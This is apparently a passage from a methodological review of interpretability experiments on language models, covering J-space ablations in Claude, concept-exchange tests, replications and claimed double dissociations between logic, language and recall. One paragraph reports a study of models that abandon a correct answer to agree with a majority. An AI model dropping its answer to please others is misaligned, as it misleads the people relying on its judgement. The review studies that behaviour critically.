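| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of the ablation |
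|---|---|---|
| MMLU | choose one of four answers to an exam question | almost none |
| SQuAD | find the answer in a passage | almost none |
| Sentiment | label a text as positive or negative | almost none |
| CoLA | judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | almost none |
| Odd-one-out | pick the item that does not belong | almost none |
| Two-hop questions | answer by way of an unstated fact | from near ceiling to near zero at heavy strength |
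| TriviaQA | recall a fact | falls |
| Analogy | complete a comparison | falls |
| Translation | rewrite a text in another language | falls |
| Summarisation | condense a text | falls below a much smaller intact model |
| Sonnets | write rhyming verse | falls below a much smaller intact model |

Anthropic invited comment from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the paper. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) conclude that the ablation leaves most basic capacities intact and selectively impairs tasks that need flexible reasoning.

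That reading depends on deciding which tasks are flexible before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to choose the label to fit the result, as translation shows. In *No Space Like J-Space*, the blogger thezvi explains the loss of translation by saying that it needs abstractions. Had translation survived, one could have called it an automatic skill that the model had practised on enormous amounts of text. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives that explanation for why Claude can still continue a Spanish passage in Spanish after an edit to its J-space.

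### Answers already in the prompt

In all five spared tasks, the answer is already in the prompt or comes from a short list of labels. The harmed tasks mostly require words that aren't in the prompt, although a summary can reuse much of the original's wording. Perhaps the J-space carries concepts that the model has to produce itself, whether or not it reaches them by reasoning. This would be unsurprising, because the J-lens is used to find directions that lead to future words.

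This explanation fits two of the spared tasks better than a loss of reasoning does. MMLU's 57 subjects include mathematics and physics, where many questions take several steps. Finding the odd one out requires the model to infer an unstated category, much as an analogy requires it to infer an unstated relation, yet the ablation impaired the analogy task and spared this one. One obvious difference is that the odd one out is on the list, whereas the answer to an analogy usually is not in the question.

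An experimenter could separate the two explanations by swapping the formats. The spider question could offer 4, 6, 8 and 10 as options, and the MMLU questions could be asked without options. If two-hop accuracy still fell to the 25% expected from guessing, the need to produce an answer would not explain the loss. If accuracy stayed high, the original loss would mostly be due to the need to produce an answer. The experimenter would also have to check that the intact model couldn't pick the right option without reading the question.

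### Recall of a single fact

The drop in TriviaQA performance matters more than the drops in translation or verse because TriviaQA largely tests one-step recall, and Anthropic lists "recalling simple facts" among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. The result suggests that this claim is too broad, though some trivia questions describe their subject indirectly and so require an extra step.

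TriviaQA is also the best available comparison for the two-hop questions, because both ask for a short factual answer in the model's own words. If weaker recall explained the whole two-hop loss, recall of single facts would have to fall sharply too. For example, if the ablated model answered 5% of the two-hop questions and the two steps failed independently, each step would succeed only about 22% of the time, since 0.22 squared is about 0.05. But the facts in two-hop questions tend to be familiar, such as the number of legs on a spider, and should be easier for the ablated model to recall than obscure trivia. Multi-step reasoning is also the only ability that Anthropic describes as dropping to near zero. This suggests that the ablation harms two-hop answering beyond its effect on recall, though a direct test would be to ask the ablated model each step of the same questions separately.

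The exception for likely outputs may account for some of the additional harm. To complete "The capital of France is", the model has to retrieve only "Paris", which is almost certainly among its ten likeliest next words and so is spared. In the two-step spider question, the ablation spares "8" but can remove "spider", which the model also needs but which is unlikely to be a candidate for the next word. The ablation would therefore impair the model more on the two-step question even if the model used the J-space equally for every fact it retrieved.

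Sparing likely next words from the ablation protects the answer only partly, because the model may retrieve "Paris" at an earlier token, where it is not a likely next word. An experimenter could measure the effect of this exception by also sparing the vector for the intermediate concept, "spider". If that restored the right answer, the loss would come from removing the concept and not from general disruption. The experimenter could then remove "Paris" in the one-step question while sparing every other likely output. If accuracy on both kinds of question fell equally, the J-space would be no more important for chaining than for recall.

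### Difficulty and length

The intact model answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, so low initial accuracy cannot explain the two-hop result. MMLU was probably harder for the intact model, since even strong models make some mistakes on it. If the two-hop score started above the MMLU score and ended below it, rescaling both scores in the same way could not remove the difference between their losses.

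The intact model got more two-hop questions right than MMLU questions, but the two-hop questions may still have been more fragile because they require a written answer. Wang and Bagci found written answers more fragile than multiple-choice answers.

Length is a poorer explanation. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, having it either write out its working or answer directly. Ablation reduced its performance less when it wrote out its working. If damage simply accumulated with length, the reduction should have been greater, because written working uses many more tokens.

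This is good evidence against a pure length account, and it fits the view that the ablation disrupts unstated intermediate results. But the written version probably had larger margins, and it may also have benefited from the exception for likely outputs, which protects an intermediate number only when the model is about to write it.

### Is the ablated model just a weaker model?

Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 kept its MMLU score after the J-space ablation, but its summaries and poems fell below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. General weakness of the kind found in a small intact model doesn't explain this pattern, because one might expect such weakness to move Sonnet's scores towards Haiku's on every task.

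MMLU provides more evidence than the easier spared tasks about whether the ablated model has become more like Haiku. If Sonnet and Haiku both score near the ceiling on sentiment, the ablated model could have become more like Haiku and still have a normal sentiment score.

However, a damaged large model may not behave like a small intact one. Haiku learned to write summaries with the capacity it has, while the ablated Sonnet has to write them without signals it normally uses. General damage could leave a model able to choose from a list but ruin its longer writing, since one bad sentence can spoil a sonnet. A better comparison would be Sonnet itself after untargeted damage, such as noise added until its summaries were as poor as the ablated model's. If two-hop accuracy then stayed high, or MMLU also fell, general damage would be a much weaker explanation. If the noise reproduced the whole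 pattern, the pattern would not be specific to J-space ablation.

### Control ablations in other models

Wang and Reid repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B. They took questions the model had answered correctly and measured how many it still answered correctly after each ablation.

| Directions removed from Qwen3.6-27B | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| One unrelated word | 100% |
| Concept that the question is about | 72% |
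| Answer | 53% |
| Ten lens vectors that best reconstruct the activation | 64% |
| Ten fixed random words | 97% |

The results confirm that it matters which lens directions one removes. But the ten random words are mostly irrelevant to the question, so their directions probably carry little of the activation. The control therefore shows that ten active word directions matter more than ten inactive ones, but leaves open whether they matter more than ten equally active directions of another kind, such as sparse autoencoder features that carry the same variance.

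The loss in Qwen was also far smaller than the collapse in Claude. Wang and Reid used a different model and different questions, so their result neither contradicts the original nor closely replicates it. Removing the answer's direction did more harm than removing the ten-vector set, which suggests that lens directions carry final answers as well as the concepts that lead to them.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) made a better-matched comparison to test whether the J-space is necessary for working out who did what to whom. Given a sentence about one person treating another, the model had to say who did the treating. The control task called for the same kind of answer, one of the two people, but the clue was a profession. The researchers measured the share of the right answer's margin that the ablation removed on each task, then subtracted the control task's share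 from the role task's. If the ablation halved the margin on roles and cut the margin on professions by a quarter, the damage specific to roles would be 25 percentage points.

Removing the ten most active lens directions caused specific damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT, one of Google's open models, but not in Gemma-3-12B or Qwen3.6-27B. The control was a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, which is weak, like any isotropic control. The negative results in the other two models are more informative, because a weak control makes an effect easier to find. The study shows that in some models, removing the most active J-lens directions can harm one kind of relational processing no more than simple recall. It doesn't overturn the two-hop result, because assigning people to roles is different from chaining facts.

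### Exchanging the intermediate concept

Even a perfectly controlled ablation would leave it unclear what the J-space contributes. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, describe two networks that fail in the same way when an experimenter cuts the connection between their two parts. In one, the first part works out the whole answer and the second only passes it on. In the other, the first part sends an intermediate result, which the second combines with its own knowledge.

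He and Wu separate these cases by transplanting a message between two inputs. In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They take the message one part of the network sends while processing the second input and insert it while the network processes the first. If the receiving part doesn't use the message, the network answers "room". If it passes on a finished answer from the message, the network answers "kitchen". If the message contains only "Bill" and the receiving part looks up his location in its own memory, the network answers "hospital". On small networks built to compute in a known way, the test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

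Gurnee and colleagues similarly replaced the intermediate concept's direction with another on two-hop questions, which changed the answer to the one the new concept implies in 54 to 70% of cases. In another example from Anthropic, the same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the answers to four questions to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A direction that only supplied a finished answer could not produce four different ones, so the model must have combined the new country with each question.

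The France example is one of the successes, which made up 40% of all such exchanges. Wang and Reid obtained a success rate of 42% in Qwen. Their rate for two-hop questions was 52%, just below the original range. The exchanges were far from controlling the answer completely, but in each success the model gave the answer that the experimenter had predicted.

The example is also evidence against the view that the J-space is used only for chaining reasoning steps. Once the model has identified the country as France, finding its capital or currency takes one retrieval. The exchange redirects those retrievals, so the model can use the J-space for one-step recall, which makes the decline on TriviaQA less surprising.

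In another experiment, the researchers split the representation of an intermediate concept into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component redirected the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they clamped the J-space so that its contents could not change in response, swapping the remainder redirected the answer in only 6% of cases. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to have passed through the J-space.

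This comparison avoids the main weakness of the ablation because it uses the same questions and answer format throughout. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since Anthropic describes the J-space patterns as smaller than the other representations. But clamping may exaggerate the drop to 6%, because holding the original concept fixed also supports the original answer. It would help to know how often clamping the J-space to the original concept blocks an exchange of the answer itself.

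### Nanda's review and replication

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered a simpler explanation of the exchanges. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might share a component for anything French. The model could then reach "Paris" by adding that component to one for "capital city", without identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Replacing "France" would change the answer because it would also partly replace "Paris".

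If that were the whole explanation, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work at about the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive, and accepts that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory that the J-lens reads imperfectly. He is less sure about the detailed properties the paper attributes to that memory.

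Nanda's own replication, with two junior researchers, gave mixed results. In Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect on multi-hop questions, and swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic experiments would have been less open to that objection, but neither replicated. He says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. The multilingual and spelling-error experiments did replicate.

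Nanda does not report repeating the ablation that produced the selective damage, but he gives a reason for caution about ablations with the J-lens. Its directions are imperfect estimates, so removing one takes away only part of the concept. Pushing further in the opposite direction removes more of the concept but also adds an unwanted change along the error in the estimate. This weakens the evidence from the spared tasks. A task might be spared because it doesn't depend on the J-space, or because enough of the relevant concept remained.

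The results of other replications also depend on the model and the questions. *MicroLens* (2026) used Gemma-3-4B-it and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the word "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across 25 questions that the model answered correctly, the lens showed the state before the capital at the last token, as expected if the model found them in that order. But a state and its capital may share a component, as France and Paris might.

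*Silent Dissent* (2026) studied models that had abandoned an answer to agree with a majority. The researchers pushed the activations towards the intermediate concept, or bridge, behind the original answer. At the most effective strength, Qwen3.5-4B gave its original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated bridge and 6% for pushes in random directions. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19%, 9% and 5%, and the push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The researchers chose the best strength after seeing the results and describe the experiment as exploratory. They note that a push along one direction at one position may miss how a model uses the bridge.

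### Holding a concept or chaining with it

The exchanges are good evidence that Claude uses J-space concepts as intermediate steps in at least some factual chains. The ablation indicates that the model can't easily do without them, at least on the two-hop questions tested. Neither result shows that the J-space is dedicated to reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it is. They describe a workspace also used for report, planning and other flexible tasks.

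Further ablations suggest that the J-space's role may be to hold a concept until the model needs it. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, Anthropic's researchers tested sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the start always meant "river" at the end. In preliminary results, removing the J-space didn't affect prediction of the last word when the two words were adjacent, but impaired it when a longer run of distracting words separated them. The association takes one inference step at any distance, so the added difficulty comes from carrying it across the gap. Longer sequences are also harder and contain more ablated tokens, so this experiment needs the same controls as the two-hop one.

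A second experiment gave Claude a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as one that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude then had to either name the concept or avoid it by naming something else in the same category. Removing the concept's vector from layers 18 to 22 made Claude less likely to say the word under both instructions, which suggests that those layers carry the intention to say it. Removing the vector from layers 9 to 13 had almost no effect on naming but made Claude fail to avoid the word about five times as often.

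A single process could explain this apparent double dissociation, in which the later ablation does more harm to naming and the earlier one does more harm to avoidance, because an ablation can also improve performance on a task. A model that is less likely to say "France" will avoid it more often, so the later ablation can improve avoidance. Both results could therefore come from changes in the model's tendency to say the word, if the early ablation raised it and the late one lowered it. Naming would change little after the early ablation if it was already near its ceiling.

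It is still surprising that removing a concept makes the model more likely to say it. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the model needs the early representation to suppress the obvious response. If so, the model is using the J-space for control, not to chain facts. Anthropic also found that removing the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience and of an imagined person's flatter and more mechanical, which also has no obvious connection with chaining.

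Some decisions may not depend on the J-space at all. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal state that determines how Llama-3.1-8B resolves conflicting evidence lies outside the J-space, even though the J-space contained related words such as "incorrectly" and "instead". Similarly, Dawlah and colleagues found that a linear probe could read who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but did worse on the J-space than on a random subspace of the same size.

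An experimenter could test whether Claude needs the J-space to hold an inferred concept in memory or to chain it to another fact. Claude would infer "spider" from a description and then, after some unrelated text, either name the animal or say how many legs it has. Both tasks require Claude to infer the concept and remember it across the same gap, but only the second requires using it to retrieve another fact. If ablating the J-space during the gap impaired both tasks equally, the collapse in two-hop reasoning would be better evidence of a memory for inferred concepts than of a mechanism for chaining them.

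## Claims of double dissociation inside language models

Gurnee and colleagues had no second lesion that damaged the other tasks and spared the two-hop questions. Three studies of open models report damage in both directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera compared logic with a battery of other tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared language with three kinds of reasoning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with the recall of facts. In each study the scores cross over, which a single shared capacity cannot produce if the differences are real. Any further conclusion depends on what the damaged parts of the model contain.

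### Keeping a subspace, then removing it

Most ablation studies choose a direction and look for what fails without it. Kean and Boix-Adsera instead searched for the smallest subspace that a model can manage with. At one layer, they replaced the residual stream h at every token with

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is the average over neutral text and the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps the part of the deviation that lies in the k-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. An optimiser adjusted U until the model's answers to logic problems matched the intact model's as closely as possible. The researchers repeated this for different values of k at 15 depths. The smallest k that preserves accuracy is only an upper bound, because the optimiser can miss a smaller solution. In Qwen3-8B it stalled at layers 6 to 14 until they fixed some of the dimensions by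 hand.

Each problem gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", "The desk is pink" and "Therefore, the desk is cool". The model has to judge whether the conclusion follows, and in this example it does not. The 10,720 problems cover two valid and two invalid forms of argument, each with and without a negated rule, so the word "not" does not indicate whether an argument is valid. The researchers tested the subspace on new content, on three families of phrasing absent from the optimisation data, and on nonsense words.

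Deeper layers needed fewer dimensions. Two were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. The researchers then ablated the same subspace by replacing UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ, without further optimisation. The table gives averages over the two models.

| | Intact | Logic subspace removed | Everything else removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems, three test sets | 97–99% | 50–51% | 96–99% |
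| Factual questions, word recall, Stroop task, one-digit multiplication | varies by task | almost unchanged | at or below chance |

This meets the crossover condition. Removing the subspace leaves a much lower score on logic than removing everything else does, and the order is reversed on the control tasks. Difficulty can't explain the result, because both models scored higher on logic than on two-choice factual questions (80.5% for Qwen and 85.1% for Gemma) before the ablation and lower afterwards. General damage is also a poor explanation, because removing the subspace barely changed the models' predictions on a Wikipedia passage.

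However, the second lesion is by definition the complement of the first, so the two are unlike injuries to separate brain areas. They will produce a crossover whenever one task depends on a few dimensions that the other tasks don't use. This should hold for almost any two-choice task once the model has computed the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether a passage mentions a bird, and by layer 22 the model represents the result as a single number, +1 for yes and −1 for no. If an experimenter keeps only that number, later layers can still answer correctly, but the model can't do arithmetic. If the experimenter instead sets the number to its average, accuracy on the bird task falls to chance and arithmetic is unharmed. The result is a perfect double dissociation, although the number plays no part in detecting birds.

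### A verdict already reached

The logic subspace may likewise hold a verdict, "valid" or "invalid", that earlier layers have already computed. Probe results from Qwen support this, since linear probes could read validity almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the ablation. In Gemma they reached that level at layer 24, three layers after the ablation, so the verdict may still have been forming at the ablated layer. A stored verdict would also fit the fall in the number of dimensions, because early layers have to carry the rule and the fact separately, but one number can carry the outcome once the model has combined them. When Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted Qwen's activations in the two dimensions, a straight line separated the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

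In a similar plot for Gemma, the activations cluster by argument form, whereas activations that encoded only the verdict would form just two groups. Since the form determines whether the argument is valid, the activations may retain some information about how Gemma reached the verdict, or Gemma may not have finished computing it.

The retention test can't settle this, because it leaves one or two numbers at every token, not just the last. One token might encode whether the fact affirms or denies something, while another encodes which half of the rule the fact concerns, and later layers could still combine the two. An experimenter could check by keeping the subspace at the final token and setting it to its average at every other token. If the model stayed accurate, the verdict must already have reached the final token by that layer.

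Most control tasks used the labels 1 and 2 and survived removal of the subspace at layer 22, so that subspace is not simply a channel for those labels. The subspaces found at later layers increasingly behave like one. In Qwen, keeping only the two logic dimensions also preserves the ability to distinguish sentences from nonwords starting at layer 26, and word recall starting at layer 30. At the last layer tested, the damage depends on the labels and not the subject matter. At Gemma's last tested layer, ablation lowered accuracy on factual questions in every answer format, though more for 1/2 than for A/B. The researchers suggest that Gemma has a more abstract output channel. The same search therefore finds different things at different depths, depending on the form the answer takes there. A verdict not yet translated into a label would be a natural intermediate stage.

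Most of the control tasks can't test this possibility because they don't ask whether a conclusion follows. The factual battery does include three sets of logic questions, which the researchers didn't use in any optimisation. But the reported score averages them with 56 other sets, so a 30-point fall on each of the three would lower it by only 1.5 points. Separate scores for these three sets would show whether the subspace matters to logic questions in other formats.

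A more direct test would ask the model to make an inference without judging whether an argument is valid. The prompt could give two rules, that a little cube is yellow and that a large cube is green, then state that the cube is little and ask for its colour. If the model could still answer after the subspace was removed, the subspace would represent judgements about validity. If the model failed, the subspace would be more closely tied to the inference itself, provided that the same ablation left the model able to answer equally hard questions whose answers were in the prompt.

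Neither the main text nor the appendices report a random-subspace control, but removing two random dimensions out of 4,096 would probably do nothing, so that control would add little. A better control would be to run the same search on another two-choice task, such as word recall, and remove the subspace it finds. If this abolished word recall but left logic intact, it would suggest that the method finds a "specialised" subspace for any task with two answers. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose applying their search to other tasks, but have not yet reported doing so.

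An experimenter matching a control for variance in Qwen3-8B would have to exclude a few positions, chiefly the first token, before measuring variance. From layer 6 onwards, a single coordinate carries 99.98% of the variance, and its large values occur at those positions. The logic subspaces found at late layers overlap with this coordinate no more than chance predicts, but the match would mostly reflect it if those positions were included.

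### Multi-step deduction suffers either way

PrOntoQA, one task in the battery, was built to require chains of deductions. The model is given statements about invented categories, such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", and must judge whether Hannah is a snick. Reaching a true answer takes one to three steps. Accuracy fell both when the researchers removed the logic subspace and when they kept only that subspace.

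The first loss suggests that these deductions share something with the one-step problems, perhaps a verdict that a statement follows from the premises. The second shows that the model also needs information outside the subspace. If the shared part is a verdict, a model might still be working through a longer deduction at layer 22, and so would also need the premises and any intermediate results. Kean and Boix-Adsera write that they return to this result in their discussion, but the discussion doesn't mention it. Qwen scores 73.6% when intact and Gemma scores 98.9%, so Qwen can lose only about 24 points before it reaches chance.

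The appendix describes an earlier version of this task in which every false statement named a category that was absent from the premises. Checking whether the word appeared there was enough to answer all 800 questions correctly, and Qwen scored 99.8%. In the ablation, damage to word matching would have been mistaken for damage to multi-step deduction.

The study supports the conclusion that, at the chosen layers, both models carry information essential to one-step validity judgements in one or two dimensions that the control tasks hardly use. This is narrower than a claim of "functionally specialized machinery", because the information may be only the verdict, and the one task with explicit chains gives no evidence that the subspace is dedicated to chaining.

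### Neurons for language and for kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues ablated neurons instead of directions. A neuron here is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token position separately. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks cover four domains based on networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The formal tasks include arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. A typical physical question is whether a rubber duck floats, and a typical social one is how someone feels after winning a competition.

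Every task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers gave each neuron the score

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the preference for the right answer responds to a small change in the neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.1, its score is 0.15. This estimates how much the preference would fall if the neuron took its value from the other prompt. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

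They then tested the neurons selected for one task on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. In each test, they set every selected neuron to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the prompt. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the tested tasks | Neurons from the same domain | Neurons from the other domains |
|---|---|---|
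| Language | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 3.7 |

Each row compares two lesions on the same tasks, as the crossover argument requires. Language meets the condition most clearly. Ablating language neurons lowers scores on other domains' tasks by less than half a point, and ablating other domains' neurons does equally little harm to language. Formal and physical reasoning also meet it, with statistically significant differences, but the difference for social reasoning could be due to chance (p = 0.146). These figures compare each domain with the average of the other three, so they don't establish a crossover between any particular two, such as physical and social reasoning.

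The average losses, 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them, make the specialisation look more uniform than it is. Formal reasoning has the most tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average within-domain loss to about 19 points. Some tasks are also near-duplicates. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between words like "that" and "boy", and nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic. If neurons for adding two numbers also matter for adding three, that is weak evidence about formal reasoning in general. But near-duplicates can't explain all the overlap within domains, since Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and computer code share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains do.

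The study reports no ablation of random neurons, but it makes a stronger comparison by using each domain's neurons as controls for the others. These sets are the same size and were selected by the same method, and ablating each one impaired performance in at least one domain. Average accuracy was also similar across domains, at 81 to 85%.

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, and this alone might make their neurons overlap. The researchers therefore grouped the tasks automatically, once by shared neurons and once by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 is chance, the grouping by neurons scored 0.78 and the best grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity. However, the standardised coefficient for shared domain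 was only 0.14 when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other measures, so similarity of meaning may account for a good part of the overlap.

### Misleading a model and depriving it

Giving a neuron its value from the alternative prompt does more than remove information. In the example above, neurons that signalled a plural subject now signal a singular one, which pushes the model towards "is". Han and colleagues call this procedure "actively misleading". They also tried two ordinary ablations in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the within-domain losses in percentage points.

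| Domain | Value from the alternative prompt | Mean value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The crossover remains, because removing neurons from other domains lowered scores by no more than 1.3 points in any row, and under ordinary ablation it becomes significant for social reasoning too. But the losses are small. These neurons can change many answers when they carry a false signal, yet the model gets most questions right without their normal signal. The larger losses therefore measure how much the neurons can influence the answer, not how much the model depends on them.

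The selection method also favours neurons close to the output. It scores neurons at the last token of the prompt by their effect on the choice between two answers. Tasks in the same domain often have similar answers. The answer is a number for arithmetic and many of the code problems, an inflected word for most language tasks, and the name of a feeling for the emotion tasks. Neurons that help produce numbers could therefore look like neurons for formal reasoning. The similarity check doesn't address this because it compared only the prompts.

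A comparison with GPT-2, a much weaker model, does not settle the question either. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks, but in the reasoning domains it got both prompts of a pair right only 3 to 9% of the time, where chance is 25%. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the specialisation depends on being able to solve the tasks. However, GPT-2 scored so low because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. A model that doesn't change its answer has few answer-changing neurons to find, whether those neurons compute answers or only express them.

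Arithmetic problems in digits and in words use the same neurons, even though one kind ends in "3" and the other in "eight hundred and eleven". This is some evidence that tasks don't share neurons only because their answers look alike. A cleaner test would put physical, social and formal questions in the same yes/no format. If the domains still used separate neurons, shared answers within each domain could not explain the separation.

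Selectivity also depends on how many neurons the experimenter replaces. In Qwen2.5-32B, increasing the share from 0.1% to 5% raised the within-domain loss from 18 to 43 points, but also raised the loss on other domains from 2 to nearly 17. The study's only example of free writing, about how heat ages a rubber band, used the 5% setting, which was the least selective. With the language neurons set to zero, the model explained the physics correctly but in faulty grammar. With the physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it made grammatical but false statements. These answers vividly illustrate a double dissociation, but only for one question.

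The results support a real difference between the neurons that influence answers about language and those that influence answers on formal tasks. They don't isolate multi-step reasoning, because many of the physical and social questions take only one inference. If anything, they are evidence against labeling a component "reasoning" when it was found using only arithmetic, since the neurons selected for formal tasks had little effect on answers to the physical and social questions.

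### Thirty questions of each kind

Fartale and colleagues address the contrast between one-step and multi-step tasks more directly. They compared internal activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one kind than the other, and then disabled them. Their results table shows a textbook double dissociation.

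| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, equal in number | −2% | −2% |

The test has too few questions to establish a double dissociation, although these numbers meet the crossover condition and the random ablation suggests that general damage is small. The two ablations differ by 12 points on both recall and reasoning, which is fewer than four of the 30 questions of each kind. Even if four questions failed only under one ablation and none failed only under the other, a sign test would give p = 0.125, so neither difference would pass the usual 5% threshold. If no question failed under both ablations, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 100 questions of each kind.

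A loss of 2% is also impossible in a single run of 30 questions, whether it means percentage points or a share of the intact score. The figures are presumably averages over several ablations, but the paper doesn't explain where they come from or what the reported margins of 3 and 4 points represent. The text also gives the change in reasoning after the recall ablation as 3%, while the table gives 2%, a small discrepancy in a result that rests on few questions.

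Without the intact model's scores, readers cannot judge how difficult the tasks were. Some of the reasoning questions are linguistics olympiad puzzles, which require the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. If the model solved only a fifth of these questions before ablation, a 14-point drop would be most of its score. Fartale and colleagues state that they balanced the two sets for length and difficulty, yet in one of their pairs the reasoning question is nearly three times as long as the recall question. The recall question is "What is the capital of France?", while the reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

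A reliable crossover would rule out unequal difficulty as the explanation, but the tasks would still differ in where the answer comes from. The question about Paris contains its answer, "Europe", whereas the question about France requires the model to supply a name that isn't in the prompt. The olympiad puzzles also provide the material for the answer. One circuit could therefore retrieve facts from memory and the other use information in the prompt, regardless of the number of steps. A useful control would be a one-step question with the answer in the prompt, such as "Paris is in Europe. What continent is Paris in?"

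According to the paper, early layers mainly support recall and later ones reasoning, but the layers that passed cross-validation as reasoning-specialised were 1, 2 and 18, while the recall-specialised layers ran from 3 to 25. Of the model's attention heads, 74% differed significantly between the two kinds of question, which is unsurprising because a short factual question and a long puzzle differ in many ways. The paper doesn't specify which of these components the researchers disabled.

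The abstract extends the pattern to the Llama-3 and Mistral model families, but the methods section describes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The results are best treated as a pilot study that gives a reason to run a larger experiment but doesn't establish separate circuits for recall and reasoning.

### The same control in another model

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* demonstrates that results from one model can't show what a control ablation would do in another. The researchers sorted attention heads into three roles: marking the boundaries between clauses, carrying information to the end of a clause, and looking up the truth value of a stated fact. They then set the most important heads to their average output. Their smallest ablation, which combined the three roles,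 reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 74.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 99.4% to 41.6% in Mistral.

Mistral's larger loss is weaker evidence of a logic circuit than the other model's smaller loss, because removing random heads also severely damaged Mistral, as described earlier. These scores alone would suggest that Mistral has a much clearer circuit.

The Llama-3.1-8B results have a different problem. When the task stated the facts first, the model's accuracy on the test sample was only 60.2% before ablation. After ablation it was almost exactly 55.2%, whichever role the researchers targeted and however many heads they removed. A model that gave the same answer to every question would produce this pattern. Accuracy could fall only five points before reaching this floor, so the experiment could hardly have shown that one set of heads matters more than another.

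The crossover condition doesn't apply to this study because every task is propositional logic, with no second ability for comparison. The Qwen results support the claim that the selected heads matter more to these problems than random heads do. They don't show that the heads are specific to logic, since looking up a stated fact or marking the end of a clause could help with many other tasks.

The problems could, however, provide a good test of chaining. Some take one step and others two, and with the facts stated first, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 86.4% of the one-step problems and 87.6% of the two-step ones. Most comparisons lack this match in difficulty, but part of it may come from a shortcut. A two-step problem might state that A is true and B is false, define C as "A and B", state that D is true, and ask for "C or D". The model is meant to work out C first, but D alone settles the answer.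 All three two-step examples printed in the paper allow a shortcut of this kind. Before comparing one step with two, an experimenter would have to keep only the two-step problems whose answer depends on the derived value, then check that the intact model is still about equally accurate on both sets.
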